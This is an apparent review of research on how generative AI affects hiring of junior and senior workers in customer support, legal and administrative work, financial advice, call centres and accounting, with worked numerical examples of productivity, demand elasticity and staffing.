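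Harder tests in finance and law show that much of the work is still beyond AI. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced demanding tasks in eleven fields, including those two, and the best model scored 12% overall when the test came out on 2 November. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in first place. The researchers built the 206 tasks with specialist companies to challenge the best models, so AI could score low and still do much of an ordinary analyst's or legal assistant's weekly work. They also chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out government, so the test has little bearing on routine administration.

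Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a less extreme test, trying six models on actual everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general ranking of AI ability. Epoch does research, so an audit firm might get different results, but auditors also have to produce work their colleagues can rely on.

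Unreliable AI can still change which kind of expertise an employer wants. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge. An AI company is not a typical employer, but Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles.

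AI could take over part of an auditor's expert work while making another part more valuable. An auditor who knows the accounting rules in detail and one who can tell when a client's explanation is implausible might get the same expertise rating today. AI can already look up and apply many of the rules, so the first auditor's expertise is likely to lose more value.

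## If AI helps novice assistants and advisors most, why might firms hire fewer of them?

A tool that helps beginners most makes each of them more productive, but an employer has a reason to hire more of them only if there is more work to do or if beginners become the cheapest way to do it. In early experiments with generative AI, beginners and weaker performers usually gained most. Those experiments measured what people produced on the tasks they were given, but not how many people employers then wanted.

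### Two early experiments

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. They answered technical questions from small American businesses in text chats that lasted about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. Agents got the tool in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in output among agents who had just received it with the change among those who had not (a method called difference-in-differences).

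The tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and did slightly worse on quality. Agents who had the tool from their first day were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The developers gave extra weight to top performers' conversations when training the tool, so it probably passed on some of what those agents knew.

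In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how ChatGPT affected professional writing in early 2023. They gave 453 graduates, including managers, consultants and grant writers, two tasks from their own line of work, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT. That half finished the second task about 40% faster than the others, and graders who did not know who had used AI marked their work 18% higher.

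ChatGPT helped weaker writers catch up with stronger ones. Without it, marks on the first task were a fair guide to marks on the second (a correlation of 0.41). With it, the correlation fell to 0.14, because people with low first marks improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high first marks kept them and only worked faster.

### Later results are more mixed

AI can also narrow the performance gap between more and less educated people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to answer an imaginary boss's email by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people who had not. With AI, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations.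 Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

AI can make stronger workers perform worse, not just help them less. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, all with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant. Customers' ratings of the weakest fifth rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of the strongest fifth fell by 0.28. The strongest agents' customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Agents handle several chats at once, and the strongest ones spent longer in other chats before replying when they used AI. Even the strongest agents were beginners, so the result may not apply to veterans.

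In some jobs, AI helps experienced workers most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which mainly the experienced ones became more productive and beginners benefited little. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices tend to gain most on simple, well-defined tasks, the kind studied in over 70% of the experiments they reviewed. They found mixed evidence on complex tasks. The early results are therefore a better guide to a support agent's standard enquiries than to a difficult tax or legal case.

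### Does more output per worker mean more jobs?

Suppose labour is a firm's only cost, the wage is fixed and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. If workers become A times as productive, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond: a 1% fall in price raises sales by about e%. Sales then grow by a factor of A^e. Each worker produces A times as much, so employment changes by this factor:

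A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If e is 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saving in labour. The next table shows other cases. A 40% cut in the time a task takes raises productivity by 67%.

| Rise in productivity | Employment if e = 0 | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, as for the support agents | −13% | −7% | +7% |
| 30% | −23% | −12% | +14% |
| 67%, as for the writing tasks | −40% | −23% | +29% |

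A larger gain in productivity is worse for workers if demand responds weakly to lower prices and better if it responds strongly. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could expand massively if programming became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising.

The formula overstates how well workers fare, because most firms have costs other than labour. If labour is half the cost of each unit, a 30% rise in productivity lowers the price by only 11.5%. Even with e at 1.5, sales then grow by 20%, which is less than the rise in productivity, so employment falls by 7.5%. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall and employment drops by 23%.

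Gains across a whole job can also be much smaller than gains on a single task. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which users estimated that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working hours. A gain that small would change employment by less than 3% for any elasticity between 0 and 2.

### Which workers would the firm keep?

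The formula doesn't distinguish between novices and experienced workers, but a tool that helps only novices also changes which workers a firm wants to employ. In a hypothetical support office, novices resolve two issues an hour and earn $10 an hour, while experienced agents resolve three and earn $15, so each issue costs $5 in wages whoever resolves it. AI then raises the novices' output to 2.7 issues an hour and leaves the experienced agents' output at three. The office still has 50 issues to resolve every hour.

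| | Novices | Experienced agents | Wages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | $250 |
| AI, and the firm keeps its experienced agents | 7.4 | 10 | $224 |
| AI, and the firm employs only novices | 18.5 | 0 | $185 |

If the firm keeps its experienced agents, all the job losses fall on novices, the only people the tool helped. A firm might keep its experienced agents because it needs them for cases the tool handles badly, or because leaving vacancies unfilled is easier than dismissing people.

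Employing only novices is cheaper and nearly doubles the number of novice jobs. Experienced agents could compete only by accepting about $11.11 an hour, which would reduce their pay advantage over novices from 50% to 11%. Something similar happens in Autor and Thompson's model when machines take over expert tasks.

Novices may not keep their $10 either. If the tool also makes up for missing education, as in the Argentine experiment, they compete with people who could not have done the job before. Noy and Zhang think the same could happen to programmers if working with AI takes only basic knowledge of programming. But if checking the output takes an expert, programmers' pay could rise.

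Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits, so their results are compatible with any row of the table. They point out that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or look for AI to replace them.

### Could the firm do without the novice?

Noy and Zhang's results suggest that ChatGPT could do some writing tasks alone, so an employer could reasonably question whether it needs the writer. A third of the people with ChatGPT submitted its first answer unedited. Most of those who edited spent only a few minutes on it, and the time they spent was unrelated to their marks. On average, people using ChatGPT scored no higher than the unedited ChatGPT answers that graders also marked. The weaker writers caught up largely because everyone was submitting similar work from ChatGPT.

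The tasks were unusually easy to hand over, though, because a short prompt could describe each one completely and none required knowledge of a particular company or careful fact-checking. Two weeks later, about a third of the people who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. A novice who has this information still adds something, at least until the employer gives it to the AI.

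At Alibaba, AI was already both replacing and helping customer support agents in 2024. A chatbot dealt with customers first, and an agent took over only if the chatbot failed. An experiment among the agents could measure how much the AI assistant helped them, but not how many more agents the company would have needed without the chatbot.

### Legal and administrative assistants

AI can speed up much of legal assistants' work with documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool for reviewing debt cases that the court may decide by default because the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. The paper also summarises two experiments with law students. In one, GPT-4 saved a lot of time on drafting with little change in quality. In the other, AI highlighting cut the time to work through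 legal complaints by 30%, while AI summaries made no difference. Students are fairly inexperienced, so these two experiments show that AI can help novices but not whether it helps them more than veterans.

Whether the time saved leads to assistants losing their jobs depends partly on who does the extra legal work. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that more Americans are doing their own legal work. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades and then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was 6.6 percentage points larger than in prisoners' cases and was especially strong in several types of case that involve a lot of drafting.

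Some of these people would otherwise have dropped their claims, so not all of them were clients lost to law firms. Households' spending on legal services also stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. But if cheaper drafting mainly leads people to draft their own documents, the amount of legal work can grow a lot without creating jobs for assistants. The elasticity formula doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that workers in the occupation do all the extra work.

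Work is also moving between law firms, although much of this began before generative AI. In 2025 the largest American firms reported 13% more revenue on almost the same number of billable hours, while demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, offer a model in which an expensive firm can lose work while raising its price.

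Suppose an hour of work costs a firm $200. Clients will pay up to $300 an hour for 60 hours of standard work and up to $500 an hour for 20 hours of difficult work. The firm charges everyone the same rate.

| | Profit at $300 an hour | Profit at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before cheaper rivals improve | $8,000 on 80 hours | $6,000 on 20 hours |
| After rivals using AI take 40 hours of standard work | $4,000 on 40 hours | $6,000 on 20 hours |

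The firm does best by charging $300 at first and $500 afterwards. Its hours fall from 80 to 20, and most of the lost hours are standard work, which it would be most likely to give to assistants and junior lawyers. The cheaper rivals may hire assistants, but probably fewer per case if AI does much of the drafting. Zhang and colleagues tracked lawyers' jobs, not assistants', so their data do not show how many assistants either kind of firm employs.

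Administrative assistants are in a similar position to lawyers whose clients start drafting for themselves. Much of the writing in the experiments resembles the letters and emails that a manager might give to an assistant. If AI can produce a decent draft in the time it takes to explain the letter, the manager may stop asking the assistant to write it. An assistant who becomes 40% faster at writing letters would then have fewer to write. Managers would find it harder to take back work that depends on knowing the people in the office, such as deciding whose meeting can wait.

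### Financial advisors and the clients who still pay

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisors, became widely available in the 2010s. The client answers questions about goals and attitude to risk, and software chooses a portfolio and adjusts it over time. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites evidence that human advisors do little to tailor portfolios to their clients. If most clients were already getting something close to a standard portfolio, the software took over one of the more routine parts of the job, even though choosing investments takes training.

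The number of human advisors in the United States still grew during the 2010s. But share prices were rising and more people were reaching retirement, and both increase demand for advice, so the growth does not show that the software helped advisors.

Clients can now also ask a general AI model. In a survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information. Demand for cheap advice may be very elastic, since many people who would never pay an advisor will ask a chatbot. But as with legal drafting, most of that extra advice creates no work for a person.

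Zhang and colleagues' model of law firms also helps to explain which clients would still pay. A client chooses the more expensive provider if:

value at stake × difference in the chance of a good result + value of the relationship ≥ difference in price

Suppose a human advisor costs $2,000 more than an AI service and finds a suitable plan for 90% of clients, compared with 80% for the AI. For a client who cares only about the plan, the advisor is worth the extra money if a suitable plan is worth at least $20,000 more than an unsuitable one. If the AI improves to 85%, that threshold doubles to $40,000. For a client who also values knowing the advisor at $500, the threshold would then be $30,000.

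As AI improves, advisors therefore lose the clients with the least at stake and keep those with large or complicated finances. This fits the official US forecast that many customers will keep relying on people for complex advice. It is less encouraging for trainees, because the small, simple accounts that advisors lose are the easiest to give to beginners. Established advisors may be able to maintain their fees, as the expensive law firm did, if their remaining clients care less about price.

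Some clients who leave human advisors for AI may still need help. *AI Financial Advice* simulates the results of following an AI model's answers to questions written by different people. The answers given to people who had not used AI for financial advice before led to about $100,000 (5.7%) less wealth at age 60 than the answers given to people who had, mostly because of lower saving. A human advisor could ask the questions that such clients did not think of. But according to research cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, the investors who could benefit most from guidance are often the least likely to get it or follow it.

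Both papers study clients. Researchers must still mostly infer how automated advice has affected human advisors' pay or the number of trainees firms hire.

### Call centres

Call centres are a better test because support agents gained so much in the experiments and employment figures are available. Demand for their work probably responds weakly to price, since customers call when something has gone wrong, and few would call more often because the company's costs had fallen. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an online essay, argues that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed. If so, e is close to 0 and higher productivity mainly means fewer agents.

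Global call centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. It fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, which had never happened before in the company's data, which start in 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

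Before ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved in step with employment in other office and administrative jobs. Afterwards, it stalled or fell while the others kept growing. A general slump in office work is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause may still be something other than AI that affects call centres in particular, such as better self-service websites.

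Employment has fallen less than the experiments might suggest. If every agent had become 15% more productive and the number of issues had stayed the same, employment would have dropped by 13%. Many centres may not use the tools, or may not use them well, and some companies that dismissed their agents soon rehired them, according to the essay. Growing companies also have more customers to support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes a study in which the firms that spent most on AI increased their workforce by 10.2% in two years, mainly in entry-level jobs that included customer service. These firms spent only about $33 a month per employee, which Steele and Cruz doubt was enough to cause that much growth.

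Some countries are still gaining jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which covers more than call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, though entry-level opportunities are a problem. AI may have helped by letting more people do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States, which makes it easier for American companies to hire abroad. The same tool could therefore shift jobs from rich countries to poorer ones, at least for a while.

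The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in early 2026, according to official figures quoted by the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine also puts annual staff turnover at American contact centres at 30% to 45%, so employers can cut staff without dismissing anyone. A centre with 100 agents that loses 40 a year can shrink its workforce by 5% if it hires 35 replacements instead of 40. The whole cut then falls on newcomers, who find 12.5% fewer openings.

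People already in the job have limited opportunities to move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, 10.8% of call-centre workers who moved to another job went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

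## What has AI done to jobs at different ranks in auditing and accounting?

Audit firms use much the same job titles everywhere, from associate to partner, so researchers can count each rank separately, whereas call-centre figures combine agents of every rank. Two large studies did this for the AI of the 2010s. One links AI to fewer juniors and the other to more, but neither finds a rise in the number of senior staff. Newer evidence indicates that accountants who use generative AI handle more work, but it doesn't show how many accountants firms then employ.

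### Two studies of the 2010s

The AI in both studies was mostly machine learning, software that learns patterns from past data. Audit firms used it to spot unusual transactions, match invoices to orders and read leases.

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used the résumés of more than 310,000 people at 36 of the largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills. Across the firms, that share rose from 0.08% to 0.37%. This is small, but a few specialists can build tools for a whole firm. They then tested whether firms with larger three-year increases in the share subsequently grew their accounting staff (people in audit and tax) more slowly.

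Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used 407,000 résumés to compare 648 offices of 163 firms from 2011 to 2019. They counted an office as using AI from the year it hired its first AI employee. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how AI use affected the number of auditors, with offices that had no AI employees at the time as the comparison group.

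In the table, the results from Fedyk and colleagues are for a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's AI share, and those from Law and Shen are for an office's first AI hire. Results in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Rank | Fedyk and colleagues, after three years | Fedyk and colleagues, after four years | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ranks | −3.6% | −7.1% | +4.3% |
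| Junior | −5.7% | −11.8% | +4.7% |
| Middle (such as managers) | (−1.7%) | (−3.3%) | +3.3% |
| Senior (such as directors and partners) | (−1.2%) | (−3.4%) | (−3.6%) |

The −3.6% estimate for all ranks is significant only at the 10% level. The junior group in Fedyk and colleagues' study includes people with the title of senior auditor, who may lead fieldwork, so the drop is not just among new graduates.

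Both studies found that clients of firms or offices with more AI had fewer serious errors in their published accounts. Fedyk and colleagues found that fees per audit were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three, but Law and Shen found no change in fees.

### Slower growth or fewer jobs?

Law and Shen's first objection to the earlier study by Fedyk and colleagues is that it measured growth in staff. Suppose a firm's accounting staff would have grown from 1,000 to 1,200 in four years. The study's estimate implies that with more AI it would have grown to 1,129, so the firm need not have cut any jobs. By the study's own totals, accounting staff at the 36 firms grew from about 54,000 in 2010 to about 99,000 in 2019. Accounting's share of the firms' workforce fell from 35.5% to 32% as they expanded in consulting.

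The objection is a fair criticism of the claim that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors", but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Law and Shen's 4.3% is also measured relative to comparable offices. If AI slowed growth, offices with AI should have ended up with fewer auditors than those offices, but Law and Shen found they had more.

### Can the level of comparison explain it?

A firm can employ fewer auditors overall while the office that hires its AI staff grows. Suppose a firm has two offices with 100 auditors each and hires an AI specialist in the first. The new tools let the firm do the same work with 190 auditors, and it moves some work to the first office, leaving 105 auditors there and 85 in the second. A study of firms would find a 5% drop in auditors, but a study of offices would find that the office with the specialist grew and the other shrank.

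Offices without AI staff may also use AI. Partners told both research teams that firms develop their AI tools centrally. Law and Shen argue that local AI staff still matter because they adapt the tools and train colleagues. The partners Law and Shen interviewed also said that local offices choose which tools to use. But if the second office in the example uses the same tools as the first, comparing the two doesn't measure the effect of AI.

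However, Law and Shen report that their main results hold when they date adoption from the first AI hire anywhere in the firm. Both offices in the example would then count as using AI, and together they would show an average fall. Moving work between offices therefore cannot fully explain the results.

### Differences in method

Fedyk and colleagues compared firms of similar size in the same year and controlled for membership in the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), but firms can differ in many other ways. For example, a firm moving into consulting might hire many AI specialists for its consulting clients and add few auditors, even if AI has no effect on audits. The study would include those specialists because it counted AI staff across the whole firm. Deloitte had the highest share of AI staff among the Big Four and was the only one with clearly more consultants than accounting staff.

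Law and Shen compared each office with itself over time, which accounts for constant differences between offices but not for changes such as a local boom. An office that expects to win more clients may hire an AI specialist and ten junior auditors in the same year, with neither decision causing the other. Law and Shen acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat their main estimate as causal.

In one of two checks, the researchers shuffled each office's hiring date at random 2,000 times. The real dates gave a much larger estimate than the shuffled ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the same result could appear if offices were hiring all kinds of staff during a boom.

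In the other, they used the share of workers in each state with information technology degrees to predict which offices would hire AI staff. They assumed that a good supply of such graduates makes AI hiring easier but doesn't otherwise affect the number of auditors. The result implies that using AI more than doubles an office's auditors, compared with a 4.3% increase in the main analysis. That is too large to be believable, and states with many technology graduates probably had growing audit offices for other reasons, such as more new companies needing audits.

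The studies also measure outcomes differently. Fedyk and colleagues used percentage growth and counted every firm equally. A firm that grows from 100 accountants to 300 counts as +200%, while one that grows from 10,000 to 10,500 counts as +5%. If a few small firms with little AI grew very quickly, perhaps through mergers, they could account for much of the apparent effect. Law and Shen used the logarithm of the number of auditors, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, and gave larger offices more weight.

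They also reran the earlier analysis and found that the result was robust only when the analysis adjusted for both firm size and Big Four membership. The two are closely correlated (0.7), and Law and Shen think that including both may exaggerate the statistical significance. Adjusting for both is reasonable, but it is worrying that the result depends on this choice, because the four-year estimate rests on only 117 observations, many from the same firms in overlapping periods.

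Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Fedyk and colleagues found practically no effect in the first two years. If an office hired its first AI employee in 2017, Law and Shen's data cover only the next two years, which is too short a time to show a fall that takes three or four. This could explain why Law and Shen found no fall, but not why they found a rise.

### Could automated testing create work for juniors?

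Some partners Law and Shen interviewed said headcount had risen because business was growing. That doesn't fully explain the 4.3% either, because the main estimate already adjusts for an office's number of public clients and the fees they pay. The extra auditors would have to be working for private clients or spending more time on each audit.

AI could make audits longer by finding more to investigate. Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions, whereas AI can check all of them. Suppose a client has 10,000 invoices. Testing a sample of 60, at ten minutes each, takes a junior auditor ten hours. If AI checks all 10,000 and flags 1% as unusual, someone has to investigate 100 invoices, which takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. If a better tool flags only 20, investigating them takes less than seven hours.

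Automated testing might therefore increase junior work at first and reduce it later. That would fit both studies, but neither has data on how long staff spent following up on what AI flagged, or which tools each audit team used.

Law and Shen's data on job advertisements suggest that the auditor's job came to require somewhat more expertise. After an office hired AI staff, its ads for the same job title were about two percentage points more likely to ask for cognitive skills such as problem-solving, which 52% of ads asked for on average. Demand for machine learning skills didn't change. If the simple tasks were disappearing, Autor and Thompson's theory would predict a fall in auditor employment relative to other jobs, unless demand for audits grew enough to offset the higher skill requirements.

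The estimates for juniors have opposite signs even when both studies date AI adoption by firm, and this remains unexplained. Firms that invest in AI may already have been shifting away from audit, and offices that hire AI staff may already have been growing. If both are true, the effect of AI on junior auditors could be close to zero.

### Accounting departments in other companies

Most companies also employ their own accountants. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* summarises a 2026 study in which De la Parra, Gallemore, Glaeser and Böke used more than 76 million job postings to track about 6,800 public companies from 2014 to 2023. Each "AI specialist" a company hired, whose job combined AI skills with accounting work, was associated with about five fewer postings that required accounting skills, including about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist.

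This association may not be causal, because companies choose when to hire AI specialists. For example, a company that moves its bookkeeping abroad might advertise for fewer accountants at home and hire an AI specialist to redesign the remaining work. The reorganisation would then explain both the hire and the drop in job postings.

Postings can also fall while employment stays the same. Suppose a department has 50 accountants and a fifth of them leave one year, so it advertises ten jobs. If only a tenth leave the next year, it advertises five and still has 50 accountants.

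The results cover tax, audit and financial reporting but don't show which ranks lost postings. Gallemore suggests that a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need two to oversee the process. This illustrates what could happen and is a much larger change than the study measured. AI roles made up less than 3% of postings in every area of accounting.

A client's use of AI can also affect its auditors. Companies that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and the typical company's audit costs fell by roughly $425,000. If auditors charged less because cleaner records needed less testing, some audit work may have disappeared even at audit firms that used no AI.

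### Generative AI in bookkeeping

In 2025, Choi and Xie, accounting researchers at Stanford and MIT, produced some of the first evidence on generative AI in accounting. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a software company to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software can sort transactions into categories, summarise contracts and detect anomalies, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

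Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not, according to researchers quoted by CFO Dive. About 8.5% of accountants' time moved from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms with AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and recorded transactions in 12% more detail, for example by separating bonuses from the rest of payroll.

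The 55% difference in client numbers is between accountants who use AI and those who don't, and time saved on data entry probably doesn't explain all of it. Suppose two accountants each work 40 hours a week. The one without AI has ten clients and spends 20 hours on data entry, which leaves two hours per client for other work. The one with AI has 55% more clients and spends 3.4 fewer hours on data entry, which leaves only about an hour and a half per client.

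| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10 | 15.5 |
| Data entry per client | 2.0 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Other work per client | 2.0 hours | 1.5 hours |

Accountants who use AI spend more of the week on other work than those who don't, but less time on it per client. AI may have made that work faster too. Accountants with many small, simple clients may also be more likely to use AI, in which case some of the gap would exist without it.

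The people surveyed were also unrepresentative of the profession. Nine worked for the partner firm and nearly all the others used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). The researchers acknowledge in their plan for a follow-up experiment, *Human + AI in Accounting* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), that the firms in the transaction data had also chosen to adopt AI.

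Choi and Xie conclude that generative AI can help accountants without displacing them, but their evidence that it helps is much stronger than their evidence that it won't displace anyone. If accountants really could serve 55% more clients each, a firm with a fixed number of clients would need 35% fewer of them, but a firm that had been turning clients away for lack of staff could keep everyone.

A shortage of accountants is plausible in the United States. Law and Shen note that fewer students have been enrolling in accounting courses and that accountants have been leaving audit firms, partly because of long hours and low starting pay. Some firms may therefore have fewer juniors because fewer people applied, rather than because of AI.

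### Why experienced accountants gained more

AI helped beginners most in the customer support study, but Choi and Xie found the opposite in accounting. The reason seems to be how accountants respond to the confidence score the software gives each suggestion. Experienced accountants tend to step in when the score is low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff are more likely to accept a suggestion even when its score is low. The researchers add that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of the suggestions.

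Both habits reduce the benefit of AI. Suppose the software categorises 100 transactions. It assigns high confidence to 80 and gets 95% of those right. It assigns low confidence to the other 20 and gets 60% of those right. Categorising a transaction by hand takes three minutes, and an experienced accountant gets 95% right, while a junior gets 90% right.

| Who handles the 100 transactions | Time spent | Mistakes left |
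|---|---|---|
| Experienced accountant, who redoes the 20 uncertain ones | 60 minutes | 5 |
| Junior, who accepts everything | None | 12 |
| Junior, who ignores the software | 300 minutes | 10 |
| Junior, who redoes the 20 uncertain ones | 60 minutes | 6 |

In this example, most of the experienced accountant's advantage comes from knowing when to step in. A junior who stepped in at the same times would make only one more mistake than the experienced accountant. Firms might therefore close much of the gap by requiring someone to review every low-confidence item. This would help less if juniors can't tell the right category even when they look, because someone senior would then have to do the review.

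Experience doesn't fully solve the problem. MIT Sloan reports that accountants in the study tended to follow the software's suggestions for uncertain transactions even when it proposed conflicting categories. Mistakes in the books are also easier to miss than bad answers in a customer chat. A customer may complain within minutes, while an expense in the wrong category can stay there until somebody checks the accounts.

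These results are mainly about bookkeeping. In mid-2025, Murray reported that AI had left more complex areas such as audit, tax strategy and valuation largely untouched. The results are therefore a better guide to what bookkeepers and staff accountants do than to what audit associates or partners do.

### What has changed in 2026?

AI can now attempt much larger pieces of a junior accountant's work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks involved in closing a company's books each month, such as reconciling accounts, posting invoices and calculating expenses that suppliers had not yet billed. Accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the tasks and the marking criteria.

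In July, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. It did only slightly better on data entry (58.6%) than on the schedules and accruals that need more judgement (51.0%). In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85% across four sets of professional accounting exams when given a few worked examples. Exams don't require a model to find the right figures in several files and carry them through the books.

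The models were less reliable than their average scores suggest. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right on all eight attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. At July's level of reliability, an accounting firm could use AI to draft the monthly accounts but would need someone, junior or senior, to check the draft.

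Job advertisements from the Big Four show growing demand for AI skills. The Financial Times examined 50,000 of their listings in English-speaking countries from January 2020 to January 2026. In 2022, under 2% had AI skills as a core requirement, according to *The Big Four accounting firms are now hiring more AI specialists* (2026). In 2025, nearly 7% did and almost 3% were for audit jobs, according to CFO Brew's *Looking for an accounting job?*

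Despite these figures, the Big Four may still hire more auditors than AI specialists. One of the firms pointed out that a single ad can cover several positions. For example, a firm could recruit dozens of graduates to its audit department with one ad but advertise separately for each AI engineer. Many of the AI ads were also for roles outside accounting. The figures don't show whether audit hiring rose or fell, or how many partners the firms have.

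Employers outside the Big Four are also asking accountants for AI skills. In January 2026, 30% of US job ads for accountants mentioned AI, up from 18% a year earlier, according to WICPA's *Demand grows for AI skills in accounting roles* (2026). The figures come from Datarails, which sells AI software to finance departments and so has an interest in showing that demand is growing. They don't separate ads for trainees from ads for experienced accountants.

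## Has generative AI shifted hiring from junior to senior workers?

Since 2023, junior hiring in the United States has fallen at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, and in occupations exposed to it relative to other occupations. Employment of senior workers has mostly stayed on its earlier path, so the balance has shifted towards seniors mainly because firms hired fewer juniors. Three large studies using different methods show this pattern. Economists disagree about how much of the shift AI caused, because interest rates rose, technology companies ended a hiring spree and remote work became common at around the same time.

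### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, then tracked employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

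Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

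The 16% fall quoted in many reports comes from the November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). That figure compares exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, such as a lost contract. The 19% doesn't adjust for such shocks, so the change from 16% to 19% doesn't measure how much the gap grew. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the within-firm estimates are still in the same direction but now depend more on choices of method.

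The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed ones, but hiring rates for the two groups diverged. Base pay hardly differed between them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of whether people hand tasks over to Claude (automation) or work through them with it (augmentation). For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower for those over 50. Augmentation was not linked to falling employment in this way. The pattern is easier to explain by AI than by a general slump, although occupations with more automation probably differ in other ways too.

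### Junior employment at firms that adopt AI

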